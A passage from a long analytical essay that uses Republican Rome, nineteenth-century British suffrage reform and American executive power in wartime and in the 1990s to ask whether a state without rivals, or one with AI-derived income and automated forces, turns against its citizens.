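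The invasions of the Cimbri, a people from northern Europe, are a better test because they put Italy itself in danger. In 105 the Cimbri and their allies destroyed two Roman armies at Arausio, now Orange in southern France. Romans kept quarrelling, and two years later the trial of a defeated commander set off a riot in which a stone hit the most senior member of the Senate. But no general turned his army on the city, and voters elected Marius consul for each year from 104 to 100, against the normal rules, to deal with the invaders. He defeated the last of them in 101. In 100, followers of the tribune Saturninus murdered a candidate for the consulship, and a crowd then killed Saturninus inside the Senate house.

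The timing is roughly what Sallust would have predicted, since the worst violence came after the danger had passed. But he doesn't mention that the emergency had also got Romans used to leaving one man in command year after year. Threats seem to have both united Rome and strengthened its executive to some extent, though American wars and the decade after the Cold War make it easier to judge whether threats unite a country or mainly strengthen its executive.

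Sulla's march on Rome in 88 BC is harder to fit into this account. Mithridates was a serious enemy, but he was a long way from Italy, and Sulla and Marius were fighting over the command against him, which promised a fortune to whoever held it.

### Propaganda, armies and money

Nasica's warning, which looks impressive because it came true, may not be his. Kajanto thinks the argument almost certainly came from Posidonius, a Greek writer whose history of Rome ran to about the time of Sulla, though other scholars credit Nasica with it. The Greeks certainly had the general idea before the Romans. Plato had written that fear of the Persian king Xerxes united the Athenians, and *Metus Hostilis as a Factor of Roman History According to Sallust* (Koutroumpas, 1988) traces the theory to Aristotle's *Politics*.

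The historian A. W. Lintott also saw political motives behind the theory, arguing that it developed from propaganda. He made the argument in a 1972 article on Roman moral decline, in a passage that the economist Brad DeLong reproduces in *The rise of the Roman Empire was not due to wild dissipative partying* (2018). After the killing of Tiberius Gracchus, some people claimed that Nasica had been right, and that without Carthage Rome had produced demagogues and would-be tyrants. Scipio Aemilianus, the general who had destroyed Carthage, needed a different explanation and blamed Greek luxury. Sallust and later historians combined the two explanations.

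Lintott accepts that the empire divided Rome. He thinks economic pressures were strong and that competition within the governing class had become fiercer, which is much of what Sallust observed. But he rejects treating wealth, new social customs and political conflict as a single moral decline, because none of them is enough to explain the others.

Soldiers' loyalty to their generals is probably the most important explanation for Sulla's march on Rome in 88 BC. In the system that Polybius describes, infantrymen owned property and could owe 16 years of service before the age of 46, and nobody could hold political office without serving for ten years. Wars overseas kept men in the same army for years at a time. In 107 BC Marius enrolled volunteers who owned no property, which probably hastened a change already under way. These soldiers depended on their general for plunder and later for land.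 Polybius had expected the Senate's control of supplies to restrain commanders, but it had much less effect on a general who could pay his men out of conquered territory. All but one of Sulla's senior officers refused to march on Rome, but the march went ahead because the soldiers followed him.

Inequality gave ambitious politicians a following. Rich Romans put war profits into large estates worked by slaves, and Sallust wrote that soldiers' families lost their homes, though historians disagree about how many small farms disappeared. Tiberius Gracchus could offer land to people who had lost theirs, and generals later could too.

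Money from the provinces also made holding office more valuable. *Political Passions and Civic Corruption* (Atkins 2018) describes how elections became more competitive and expensive in the first century BC and bribery increased. Many candidates took office already in debt, and concern about extortion by magistrates grew. Losing could ruin a politician in this position. On one traditional account, which some historians doubt, Caesar went to war in 49 BC partly because he expected his enemies to prosecute him as soon as he gave up his command.

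The private armies, the slave estates and the provincial fortunes all came from conquest, and Rome could conquer on that scale because nobody was strong enough to stop it. Supremacy may therefore have undermined the Republic even if the loss of fear, and any moral decline that followed, had little to do with it.

### When citizens stopped paying the war tax

In 168 BC Rome defeated Macedon at Pydna and took its royal treasure. The following year the Senate stopped collecting *tributum*, a direct tax on citizens' property that had paid for the army, and did not collect it again until 43 BC, when civil war had emptied the treasury. In between, most of the state's income came from plunder, mines and payments from the provinces. Rome taxed its provincial subjects heavily, but they could not vote, so this income was a kind of rent for the citizens who could. Kajanto notes that Polybius dated the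 first clear signs of decay to about this time, when the riches of Macedon reached the city.

An AI-rich government might stop needing both its citizens' taxes and their military service. The change in Rome helps to separate the two, because after 167 the Senate could manage without its citizens' taxes but still needed citizens to fight. If their influence had come from paying tax, they should have lost some of it fairly soon, but for a generation or so they gained influence. Laws passed in 139, 137 and 131 brought in secret ballots for elections, most trials and legislation, which made it harder for nobles to check how people voted.

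The new income did give politicians more to fight over. In 133 the king of Pergamum, in what is now Turkey, left his kingdom to Rome. Tiberius Gracchus proposed to spend the royal treasure on equipping his new farmers, which challenged the Senate's control of public money. Ten years later his brother Gaius had the state sell cheap grain to citizens. In the passage DeLong quotes, Lintott sees nothing new or wrong by ancient standards in sharing out the profits of war, although the brothers' measures broke with the Senate's traditions.

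Citizens had begun to live partly off the state instead of paying for it. Polybius had already written that so many people had a stake in public contracts for buildings, harbours and mines that they were wary of crossing the Senate, which could give a contractor more time or release him from the contract. Such dependence weakens people when there is only one paymaster, but Rome had several, who competed for votes and later for soldiers.

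So Rome resembles a government that has plenty of AI income but still has to pay many soldiers. The Republic lasted more than a century in that condition, and broke down when its soldiers came to depend on individual commanders. Roman history has no equivalent of machines that could fight in the soldiers' place.

### What a republic of oligarchs can show

Rome was never a democracy in the modern sense. Women and slaves could not vote, citizens had to be in Rome to vote, and the assembly that elected consuls gave extra weight to the rich. Rome had no organised parties that could lose power and prepare for the next election, and no police force or professional civil service whose members might have refused an illegal order. Historians still dispute how much ordinary citizens mattered. Paleo-Paz contrasts Ronald Syme's view, in which a small ruling class made the decisions and political ideas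 were mostly for show, with later work by Peter Brunt and Fergus Millar that restored the people and their ideas to a central role.

Rome is therefore weak evidence about how a mass electorate would respond to a leader who was removing checks on his power. It is better evidence about political elites, who in both kinds of state may find that power brings greater rewards and that no foreign enemy will take advantage if they fight over it. The Republic's institutions were more than 350 years old when senators killed Tiberius Gracchus, but their age did not protect them. The damage was also slow to appear, and twelve years after Carthage fell, a fair-minded observer might well have thought Nasica's worry exaggerated.

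The Republic did widen its citizen body once during these years. Its Italian allies supplied a large share of its soldiers but could not vote, and in 91 many of them rebelled. Rome gave citizenship to most of Italy within a few years, largely to end the war. It had no serious foreign rival when it extended these rights, but it needed the allies as soldiers, and they had shown that they could fight against it. In a speech that Sallust composed for the consul Lepidus in the *Histories*, Lepidus accuses Sulla of robbing a great part of the allies of that citizenship. Lepidus was Sulla's enemy and was probably exaggerating, but Sulla did take citizenship away from several towns that had fought against him.

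## Britain's widening franchise during its nineteenth-century dominance

Britain is the hardest case for the view that a state without rivals will turn against its own people. It helped to defeat Napoleon's France in 1815, and for decades afterwards it had the world's strongest navy and most advanced industry. Rome lost its republic in a roughly similar position, but Britain's Parliament kept extending the right to vote until most adults had it.

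### Repression after Waterloo

The first years of peace went much as the Roman writers would have expected. Soldiers came home to a depression, and crowds gathered to demand parliamentary reform. In 1817 Parliament suspended habeas corpus, the rule that makes a government justify detaining someone in court, so that ministers could hold suspected agitators without trial. In August 1819 thousands of people met in St Peter's Field in Manchester to call for reform. LSE's *History of General Elections* describes how cavalry charged the crowd with sabres on local magistrates' orders. At least 15 people died in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. That winter Parliament passed the Six Acts, which, among other things, restricted large public meetings, banned private military drilling and taxed cheap political newspapers.

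The loss of an enemy probably didn't lead the government to suspend habeas corpus and restrict meetings after the war, since it had taken similar measures in the 1790s while fighting revolutionary France. The post-war suspension lasted less than a year, and the restrictions on meetings had lapsed by the mid-1820s.

Victory also left the British state with less money and fewer men to use against its own people. In 1816 the House of Commons refused to renew the wartime income tax, and within a few years ministers had cut the army by more than half. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, 2023) describes a further cut in 1827 to the Yeomanry, the part-time cavalry that landowners led and that magistrates had used at Peterloo. Ministers disbanded the units that had not been called out for ten years, removing about 21,000 men and leaving about 8,000. Taxpayers might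 have less reason to demand such cuts from a state with automated forces, which would probably cost less to keep than soldiers.

### Who could vote after each Act

Before 1832, many English boroughs that sent members to Parliament had few inhabitants left, and a landowner often chose their members. Large industrial towns such as Manchester and Leeds had no members of their own. The Act of 1832 abolished 56 small boroughs, gave seats to the industrial towns and gave the vote in every borough to men who occupied a house worth at least £10 a year.

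| Act | Electorate before | Electorate after | Increase | Main groups that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 (England and Wales) | 435,000 | 653,000 | 50% | Middle-class men |
| 1867 (England and Wales) | 1,056,000 | 1,994,000 | 89% | Working-class men in towns |
| 1884 (United Kingdom) | 3 million | 5 million | 67% | Farm labourers and other men in the counties |
| 1918 (United Kingdom) | 7.7 million | 21.4 million | 178% | Nearly all remaining men, and many women over 30 |

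Cannon's *Reform Acts*, an encyclopedia article, gives the figures for the first three Acts, and UK Parliament's *The vote for some* gives those for 1918. The figure for the years before 1832 is an estimate because nobody kept a register of voters.

The 1832 Reform Act left most men without a vote. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?*, calculates that at most 16.6% of adult men in the United Kingdom were on the register in 1847, and thinks the true figure was closer to 15% because some men could vote in several places. In the boroughs, men could qualify as householders if their home was worth at least £10 a year in rent, or about £13,000 in 2025 money for a £10 rent in 1847. Property prices varied so much that 25% of men qualified this way in the London borough of Lambeth but only 9% in Stoke. In the counties, the Act also gave the vote to tenant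 farmers, who typically voted as their landlords told them, according to a timeline in Modern History Review. Voters had to declare their choice in public until 1872.

About 40% of men still could not vote in the 1885 election, and only 28% of adults could vote in 1910. Britain was therefore never a democracy in the modern sense while it was clearly ahead of other countries. Its history is good evidence that a ruling class without a serious foreign rival can share power, but weaker evidence about whether an elected government in that position will respect existing limits.

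### Fear of revolution

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites widened the vote to prevent unrest and revolution. Britain fits its theory that rulers concede when repression would be worse for them. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, is supposed to have said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution", a remark von Knebel also cites.

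The bill nearly failed several times. Grey's party, the Whigs, favoured limited reform, and their opponents, the Tories, mostly wanted none. In March 1831 the Commons approved the bill by 302 votes to 301. Grey then had the king call an election, which became in effect a referendum on reform, and the Whigs won comfortably. The House of Lords still rejected the bill, and gave way only in 1832, after more riots and a promise from the king to create enough new lords to pass it.

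Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, use the election of 1831 to test whether fear made a difference. Between August 1830 and the following spring, farm labourers in southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from farmers. Historians have recorded 2,818 of these "Swing riots", named after the mythical Captain Swing whose signature appeared on threatening letters. Most took place between the elections of 1830 and 1831, and some of England's 244 constituencies had many nearby while others had none. Aidt and Franck estimated an equation of this form:

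$$W_{1831} = a + f(W_{1826}) + bR + \text{controls}$$

Here $W$ is the percentage of a constituency's seats that Whigs and their Radical allies won in a given year, and $R$ is the number of riots within ten kilometres. The controls include earlier support for reform, the local economy and the influence of patrons. They found that $b$ was 0.47, so reformers won about five percentage points more of the seats in a constituency with 12 riots nearby than in one with a single riot.

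Several checks support the result. The riots did not predict how the same places had voted in 1830, before nearly all of the violence, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. Because the riots spread along the roads from the Kent village of Sevenoaks, Aidt and Franck could also use walking time from Sevenoaks to predict how many riots a place would have, and this method gave a larger effect.

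The size of the main effect is less certain. The reformers' average share of seats rose from 42.9% to 56.6% between the two elections, and Aidt and Franck say the riots explain about half of the increase. Based on their own figures, the proportion appears closer to a third. The average constituency had between nine and ten riots nearby, which would account for about 4.5 of the 13.7 percentage points.

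The labourers who rioted got nothing from the reform, and most of them or their sons had to wait until 1884 to vote. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the poor. That's plausible, but it fits the theory only loosely, because the people who made the threat did not receive the concession. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), their later study of the Commons vote of March 1831, finds that peaceful agitation and mass support were also important. Some members backed reform out of self-interest, especially when their counties stood to gain seats.

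The Chartists are a bigger problem for the theory. This working-class movement published a People's Charter in 1838 that demanded the vote for all men over 21 and a secret ballot. It was far better organised than the Swing rioters, and strikes and riots accompanied its campaigns. Courts jailed many of its leaders, and Parliament rejected its petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848 and did not extend the vote again until 1867. Either the elite was less frightened than in 1831, or repression had become easier.

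### Paying for a police force

Cox and colleagues' explanation of the 1832 Act might account for both. England had professional police in only a few places, because landowners and Whig politicians feared that the Crown would control the police. Gentlemen kept order themselves by serving unpaid and subscribing to private associations that prosecuted thieves. The Swing riots made this arrangement expensive. On this account, voters near the riots turned to the Whigs because they wanted more effective repression.

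The Whigs first had to make a police force safe for the people who would pay for it. In 1831 they put all civil spending under Parliament's control. The 1832 Reform Act then reduced the influence of the king and his allies over elections, and gave the vote to property owners who were independent enough to resist them. In 1835 the Municipal Corporations Act required towns to have elected councils and police forces. By 1837, policing took up 23% of the budget in 81 towns with new forces.

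Cox and colleagues check their account against the same Swing riots. MPs for counties with more rioters were more likely to support the motion that brought down the Tory government in November 1830. Sir Edward Knatchbull, who led the Tory rebels, opposed parliamentary reform, so he is very unlikely to have been trying to prevent a revolution by conceding reform. Towns with Swing rioters nearby later spent about 35% more per head on police than other towns. MPs whose counties had more riots were no more likely than others to talk about disorder in debates on reform.

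This evidence is not decisive. The difference in police spending is only weakly significant, and it appears six or seven years after the riots. Members might have avoided speaking publicly about their fears. A farmer whose barn had burned down might have wanted both police and reform, and Cox and colleagues accept that both motives could have played a part.

If they are right, though, the first great extension of the British franchise was partly a bargain over the means of repression. The state needed taxpayers' money to fund a police force, and taxpayers would not pay until they had control over it. By the time the Chartists marched, many towns had police, although the government still relied heavily on troops. A government that could pay for automated enforcement out of AI income would not need to offer anyone the vote in return.

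### Public services and party advantage

*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) gives a reason for reform that does not require a threat. When few people can vote, politicians can win by giving jobs, contracts and other favours to individual members of the elite. Such favours win fewer votes in a large electorate, so politicians compete by offering things that benefit many people at once, such as clean water. Most of the elite may be better off as a result, and may therefore vote to share power.

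They cite changes in nineteenth-century British public spending and political competition as support. But spending on water or policing could rise for several reasons, so the increase doesn't show what politicians had in mind. The political scientist Przeworski quotes another of their findings, that wider voting in England does not seem to have moved much wealth from the elite to new voters. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's view that people wanted the vote because it would guarantee redistribution.

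This explanation offers a little more hope for a country with decisive AI superiority, because it doesn't depend on the elite being afraid. But it assumes that rich people cannot easily buy what they want privately. In a Victorian city, they had to breathe the same air as everyone else and could catch cholera from a shared water supply. People who owned most of an automated economy might not need public services, or might get the government to provide them without an election.

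Party competition seems to have mattered most in 1867. A Liberal reform bill had failed because the party was divided, and the Conservative Benjamin Disraeli then got a more radical one through a House of Commons in which his party had no majority. He hoped to take the credit and win over new voters, but the Conservatives lost the next election. There was also some public pressure, and in 1866 a Reform League meeting in Hyde Park turned into a confrontation with the police. In their study of the Swing riots, Aidt and Franck could separate the effect of unrest from that of the campaign for reform. This is hard to do for the Acts of 1867 and 1884 because, as they point out, organised groups encouraged the protests before both Acts to influence the government.

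Disraeli could offer a wider franchise than his opponents because each party expected to lose some elections and return to power later. A future government with decisive AI superiority might still face such competition, but only if its opponents could campaign effectively and take office when they won.

### Soldiers and the Act of 1918

The connection with military service is clearest in 1918. Conscription had begun two years earlier, and millions of men were away fighting. Under the old rules a man had to live at a qualifying address for 12 months before he could register, so soldiers in barracks or abroad could not vote. Peplow (2018), in *The Representation of the People Act, 1918*, considers this the main reason all the parties agreed that reform was needed. The Act let servicemen vote at 19, while other men had to be 21, and barred conscientious objectors who had refused war work from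 voting for five years.

War service explains women's votes less well. Many of the women who had done war work were single and under 30, and the Act excluded them. It gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification, often through their husbands. Cannon notes that most members of Parliament had accepted votes for women in principle by 1897. He thinks the war mainly allowed politicians to give way with some dignity.

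The Act of 1918 is weak evidence about the effects of dominance, because by then Britain had spent nearly four years fighting a powerful rival. The earlier reforms are evidence against the importance of external threats. Britain passed them while it had a small volunteer army and little reason to fear invasion, so rulers who shared power only when they needed soldiers would have had no reason to pass them.

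### How dominant Britain was

Historians disagree about how far ahead Britain was even at its peak. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain never made much more than a fifth of the world's manufactured goods. Its navy could protect its trade and its coast, but its army was too small to defeat a major European power alone. Paul Schroeder, a historian of diplomacy, argued that Britain and Russia were both dominant powers after 1815. In 1859 fear of a French invasion led thousands of British men to join volunteer rifle corps. By 1884 Germany and the United States were catching up industrially.

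Britain's dominance fell far short of decisive AI superiority. A coalition could have resisted Britain, and British leaders knew it. Someone who believes that fear of an enemy holds a state together could therefore argue that Britain always had some rivals. But this doesn't explain the reform of 1832 very well, because Britain faced little danger from foreign armies at the time. The foreign event that most worried its ruling class was probably the French revolution of July 1830, which overthrew a king.

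### What Britain still needed its people for

Britain's rulers had other reasons to bargain with their people. Workers ran the mines, mills and railways on which the country's lead depended, and they could strike. Ordinary households paid much of the government's revenue through taxes on goods such as tea, sugar and beer. Even after towns set up police forces, holding down a large part of the population would have required many thousands of men willing to do it.

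Britain's history refutes the claim that losing external rivals is enough to make rulers take power back from citizens, or even to stop them sharing more of it. It leaves open the narrower claim that losing rivals is harmless only while rulers still need people, because Britain needed its workers and taxpayers throughout its dominance.

We could not test that narrower claim if we treated every extension of the vote as proof that rulers needed the new voters. The Equal Franchise Act of 1928 is hard to explain this way. It lowered the voting age for women from 30 to 21 and added about five million voters. The First World War had ended ten years earlier, the government was not recruiting a mass army, and no revolution was in prospect. Women's work and taxes gave them some bargaining power, and politicians may have hoped for their votes. But by then most people in Parliament also seem to have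 found it hard to justify a different rule for women, which suggests that politicians can keep widening the vote on principle after their original need to bargain has greatly weakened.

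## American executive power in wartime and in the decade after the Cold War

Rome and Britain differ so much that it is hard to say what losing a rival did to either. The United States allows a comparison within one country, because it has kept the same constitution through several major wars, a rivalry of more than 40 years with the Soviet Union, and the years from 1991 to 2001, when no other state came close to matching it. At home, presidents mostly abused their power less in those ten years than in wartime, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of an enemy keeps leaders in order.

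James Madison wrote in 1795 that no nation could preserve its freedom amid continual warfare. *How Has War Shaped American Democracy* (Crawford and Evangelista, 2025) sets his warning beside a darker one from 1941, when the political scientist Harold Lasswell feared a world of "garrison states" in which specialists in violence would run society, and legislatures and voting would fall out of use.

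### What presidents took in wartime

In April 1861, with Confederate sympathisers threatening to cut Washington off from the North, Abraham Lincoln let the army suspend habeas corpus along the route to Philadelphia. He later extended the suspension to the whole country. The Constitution allows suspension during a rebellion, but the clause appears in the article on Congress, which was not in session. After soldiers arrested a Marylander named John Merryman, Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus. The army ignored him, and Taney wrote that he had met "a force too strong for me to overcome". Congress authorised the suspensions in 1863, and the army detained at least 13,000 civilians during the war. Lincoln also went ahead with the election of 1864, though at one point he expected to lose it. In 1866, a year after the fighting ended, the Supreme Court ruled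 that military courts could not try civilians where ordinary courts were open. By then Lincoln's successor had restored habeas corpus in most of the North.

In the First World War, Congress itself gave the executive its powers. The Espionage Act of 1917 made it a crime to obstruct recruitment, and the Sedition Act of 1918 did the same for "disloyal" language about the government, the flag or the armed forces. Prosecutors filed about 2,000 cases. Eugene Debs, a socialist who had won 6% of the presidential vote in 1912, was sentenced to ten years in prison for a speech, and in 1919 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction. The government's largest round-ups of suspected radicals came more than a year after the armistice. Louis Post, a senior official at the Labor Department, cancelled more than a thousand of the resulting deportation cases. Congress repealed the Sedition Act in the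 winter of 1920–21, but the Espionage Act is still in force. President Harding released Debs at Christmas 1921.

Franklin Roosevelt's order of February 1942 let the army exclude anyone it chose from military areas. Congress made it a crime to disobey. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens, and held most of them in camps. In December 1944, a day after the administration announced that the exclusion would end, the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *Korematsu*. The Court ruled the same day that the government could not keep detaining a citizen whose loyalty it accepted. The last camp closed in March 1946. In 1988 Congress apologised and voted to pay each survivor $20,000. The Court did not disown *Korematsu* until 2018.

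Cold War spying was harder to check because few people outside the executive knew about it. From 1956 the FBI ran a programme, COINTELPRO, to disrupt communist, civil rights and other political groups, and in 1964 it sent Martin Luther King Jr an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. The CIA opened nearly a quarter of a million letters, and the National Security Agency obtained copies of millions of international telegrams from the companies that carried them. Activists revealed some of this after burgling an FBI office in 1971, as did a newspaper investigation in 1974. A Senate committee under Frank Church uncovered much more in 1975 and 1976. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the government to seek a secret court's approval before wiretapping suspected foreign agents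 inside the country.

In these episodes the courts did little to restrain the president while the danger lasted. The main exception came in 1952, during the Korean War, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills, and Truman gave them back (Koh 2025, *Concentration of Power in the Executive*). Neither Taney nor the justices of 1952 could enforce their rulings, and the outcomes differed because only Truman chose to obey.

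### Whether the powers receded

The economic historian Robert Higgs argues that a government grows quickly in a crisis and then shrinks, but not to its old size, so the next crisis starts from a higher level. He calls this pattern a ratchet and attributes it partly to ideology, because each emergency gets people used to a bigger government. The Independent Institute, which publishes his book *Crisis and Leviathan*, says the American government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900.

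For anything measurable, the claim is easy to write down. If $B$ is the level before the crisis, $P$ the peak and $A$ the level afterwards, the share of the increase that the government keeps is

$$r = \frac{A - B}{P - B}$$

The value of $r$ is 0 if the government retreats completely and 1 if it keeps everything it gained. Higgs's argument holds only if $r$ is clearly above zero.

| Measure | Before | Peak | After | Share kept |
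|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top income tax rate, Civil War | 0% (1860) | 10% (1865) | 0% (1873) | 0% |
| Top income tax rate, First World War | 7% (1915) | 77% (1918) | 25% (1925) | 26% |
| Military spending as a share of GDP, Second World War | 1.7% (1940) | 37% (1944) | 3.5% (1948) | 5% |
| Military spending as a share of GDP, Cold War | 3.5% (1948) | 14% (1953) | 3% (2000) | Below zero |

Only the First World War fits well. Measuring military spending as a share of GDP understates its growth. The American economy was about six times as large in 2000 as in 1948, so actual spending was several times higher. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), makes the related objection that the ratchet became much stronger in the twentieth century than before, and that Sweden has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy, although it stayed out of both world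 wars. Something besides war must therefore make governments grow.

Sweden also shows that a large government can be thoroughly democratic. The record fits Higgs's account better on the question that matters here, which is whether the executive kept powers that nobody else could control. Each of the worst practices ended, but the law or agency behind it often survived. In 1973 a Senate committee found four declared national emergencies still in force, the oldest dating from the banking crisis of 1933. Together they gave presidents access to some 470 special powers. Hall (2025) describes how she and Christopher Coyne extended the ratchet theory to "compounded" crises, in which several emergencies, real or perceived, add to the growth of government. The four overlapping emergencies look like an example.

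Congress did roll back executive power. In 1976, soon after Church's committee had exposed the spying, it passed a law to end the old emergencies. Congress's distrust of presidents after Vietnam and Watergate seems to have mattered more than any feeling of safety, since the Soviet Union was as dangerous as ever and had thousands of nuclear warheads.

### Ten years without a peer

A Pentagon planning document that leaked a few months after the Soviet collapse proposed that the United States keep military power no other country could rival. *Choosing Primacy* (2018) calls it an unabashed programme for perpetuating American primacy. The paper says its critics included Joe Biden, then a Democratic senator, who called it "literally a Pax Americana", and the conservative Patrick Buchanan, who saw it as a formula for endless intervention.

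The United States kept its lead while spending less. Between 1991 and 2000, military spending fell from about 4.5% of GDP to 3%, and the number of people on active duty from 2 million to 1.4 million. The intelligence agencies lost nearly a quarter of their positions over the decade, according to George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the end of it.

Presidents also met plenty of resistance at home. A Republican Congress let much of the federal government shut down twice in the winter of 1995–96 rather than accept Bill Clinton's budget. The Supreme Court let a private citizen sue him while he was in office, and struck down a law that had allowed him to cancel individual items of spending. The House impeached him in 1998, though the Senate acquitted him. Koh judges that checks and balances still held sway under Clinton and his predecessor, George H. W. Bush. (Koh served in Clinton's State Department,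 so he may be a generous judge.)

Presidents were much less constrained in using military force. Bush got a vote from Congress before attacking Iraqi forces in January 1991, while insisting that he didn't need one. Clinton sent troops to Haiti in 1994, bombed Bosnian Serb forces in 1995 and fired missiles at Sudan and Afghanistan in 1998, all without a vote authorising him. In 1999 American aircraft led a 78-day bombing campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo. The Senate had approved air strikes, but the authorisation failed in the House on a 213 to 213 tie. The bombing continued past the 60-day limit that Congress had set in 1973 for wars it had not authorised. Congress funded the campaign anyway, and the courts dismissed a lawsuit over it by members of the House.

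Koh argues that weak presidents act alone because they doubt that Congress will support them, which fits Clinton well. He also thinks that America's declining dominance forced presidents to manage one foreign problem after another. But American dominance was hardly declining in the 1990s, at least in military terms, and it probably made force easier to use, since no rival could retaliate on behalf of Haiti or Yugoslavia. The Kosovo campaign killed no Americans in combat and required no draft or new tax. It is the decade's closest example of what automated forces might allow, a war that requires so little of citizens that their representatives need not decide whether to fight it.

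Surveillance grew even as the agencies shrank. The secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved about 600 surveillance orders in 1991 and about 1,000 in 2000, and refused almost none. In 1994 Congress required telephone companies to make their networks easy to wiretap, and in 1996, after the Oklahoma City bombing, it restricted prisoners' use of habeas corpus. Terrorism and crime were enough to justify these measures without a rival state.

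### Whether safety frees people or divides them

Some political scientists would expect presidents to lose power when a rival disappears. Gibler (2010), in *Outside-In*, argues that a serious threat gives the opposition strong reasons to support the leader, even in non-democracies. The leader then uses the lack of opposition to reduce the number of institutions that can veto future policies. Karreth, Tir and Gibler, in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, add that states with threatening neighbours build large armies, which increase the leader's power at home. Thompson (1996), in *Democracy and peace*, argues that early democracies were greatly helped by having already settled who would dominate their region. With less expansion to pursue, they had less reason to concentrate power.

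Gibler's theory concerns threats to a country's own territory. The United States has faced few of those since the nineteenth century, so the theory may explain Pakistan better than the United States. *A Test for Reverse Causality in the Democratic Peace Relationship* also provides some evidence against it. The paper covers wars between neighbours or involving major powers from 1816 to 1992, and finds that countries were about as likely to become more democratic as more autocratic in the periods before these wars.

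War can also widen rights, as it did in Britain in 1918. Crawford and Evangelista cite Robert Lieberman's view that armed force inside the United States has served democracy in two periods, after the Civil War and after the Second World War, when federal troops enforced Black Americans' rights. They also report Aaron Friedberg's argument that Lasswell's garrison state never arrived because Americans disliked high taxes and admired private enterprise, and because nuclear weapons spared them from mobilising a huge conventional army. His point about nuclear weapons challenges the view that a state's need for soldiers protects its citizens, since a weapon that needed few soldiers helped to keep the state small.

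The rival theory, that a common enemy unites political opponents, is a modern form of *metus hostilis*. Three calm periods in American history seem to fit it, since partisan conflict was higher after the Mexican–American War, the First World War and the Cold War. The first period ended in civil war, but Americans were fighting largely over whether to allow slavery in the West, including the land they had just taken from Mexico. As in Rome, the winners fought over what they had won, and the loss of a common enemy need not have played any part.

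In *War and strong states, peace and weak states*, Desch (1996) partly shares both views. He thought the end of the Cold War might be a "threat trough" in which states would lose both scope and cohesion. Some would disintegrate, and many would stop growing or shrink a little.

The two theories can both be right, since one is about whether other institutions can block a president and the other is about how much the parties dislike each other. Their combined effect depends on which party controls Congress. Republicans who detested Clinton checked him effectively, but members of Congress who detest the other party may be just as determined to protect a president of their own.

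### Myrick's test of whether threats unite Americans

The political scientist Rachel Myrick tested the second theory in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide* (2021). She objected that earlier work mostly compared historical eras. The Soviet threat disappeared around the time southern states were moving to the Republicans, Congress was adopting rules that rewarded party discipline, and the media were splitting along partisan lines. Any of these changes could have divided the parties even if the Soviet threat had remained.

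Her first study used speeches in Congress from 1873 onwards about 30 countries that had at some time set off a security crisis for the United States, 71 crises in all. She trained software to guess a speaker's party from the words used. If it is right only half the time, the parties talk about the country in the same way, and if it is always right, they have nothing in common. She then estimated equations of the form

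$$A_{cs} = \alpha_c + \gamma_s + \beta K_{cs} + \varepsilon_{cs}$$

where $A_{cs}$ is the software's accuracy for country $c$ in congressional session $s$, and $K_{cs}$ is 1 if that country caused a crisis during the session and 0 otherwise. The terms $\alpha_c$ and $\gamma_s$ absorb whatever is peculiar to a country or a session, and $\varepsilon_{cs}$ is the remaining error. If crises unite the parties, $\beta$ should be negative. Without the session term, it was −0.012, a fall of about one percentage point from accuracy of roughly 73%. With session terms alone it was practically zero, and with both it was −0.008 and only weakly significant. What unity there was came mainly from a handful of crises before 1940.

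The second study matched crises with 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012. Myrick scored approval of the president as 1, neutrality as 0 and disapproval as −1, then calculated the partisan gap by subtracting the other party's average score from the average for the president's party. The gap narrowed by about 0.06 to 0.08 during a crisis. By the next survey, usually a week or two later, half of the effect had gone and the rest was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Election years widened the gap by about 0.12.

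For the third, Myrick surveyed 2,500 American adults in June 2019. A fifth of them read nothing, and the others read a short report on the threat from China, attributed either to nonpartisan experts or to the Trump administration. Republicans and Democrats who read the experts' version were closer together on how threatening China was, while those who read the Trump administration's version were twice as far apart as those who read nothing. Neither version significantly changed how people felt about the other party, even when the report described an ideological battle over democracy. A later experiment, *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States*, also found no measurable change in those feelings, though it questions Myrick's suggestion that new threats will divide Americans further.

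Myrick concludes that partisanship at home has spread to foreign policy, and that a new enemy is unlikely to unite the country. The attacks of September 2001 united it only briefly, and within two years both of her measures of division had reached their highest levels to date.

This is fairly good evidence of what happens when a threat appears, but weaker evidence of what happens when an old one goes away. A few weeks of crisis, or a few paragraphs about China, are not much like 40 years of preparing for nuclear war. The session terms in the first study also remove anything that affected speeches about every country at once, as a long rivalry with the Soviet Union might have. Myrick replies that if the theory works only for the Soviet Union, it explains much less than its supporters claim, because they are testing it on the case that suggested it.

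### What losing a rival predicts

Judging by the American record, a country that loses its main rival will probably cut its army and argue more freely with its president. Its leaders will find it harder to justify locking up critics or whole ethnic groups. They may find it easier to bomb other countries without asking the legislature, and they are unlikely to give up surveillance just because their enemy is gone. The laws and agencies created in earlier emergencies will still exist when another begins, as they did when Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001.

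The 1990s don't support a much stronger conclusion. They are one decade in one country, and the economy boomed for most of it, which may have kept politics calmer. American superiority was also far from decisive, since Russia could still have destroyed the United States with nuclear weapons within hours. The government still had to recruit every soldier and pay them by taxing people's work, so cutting the army saved voters money. Ten years may also be too short, since Rome's political killings took longer than that to begin.

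## American surveillance and executive power after September 2001

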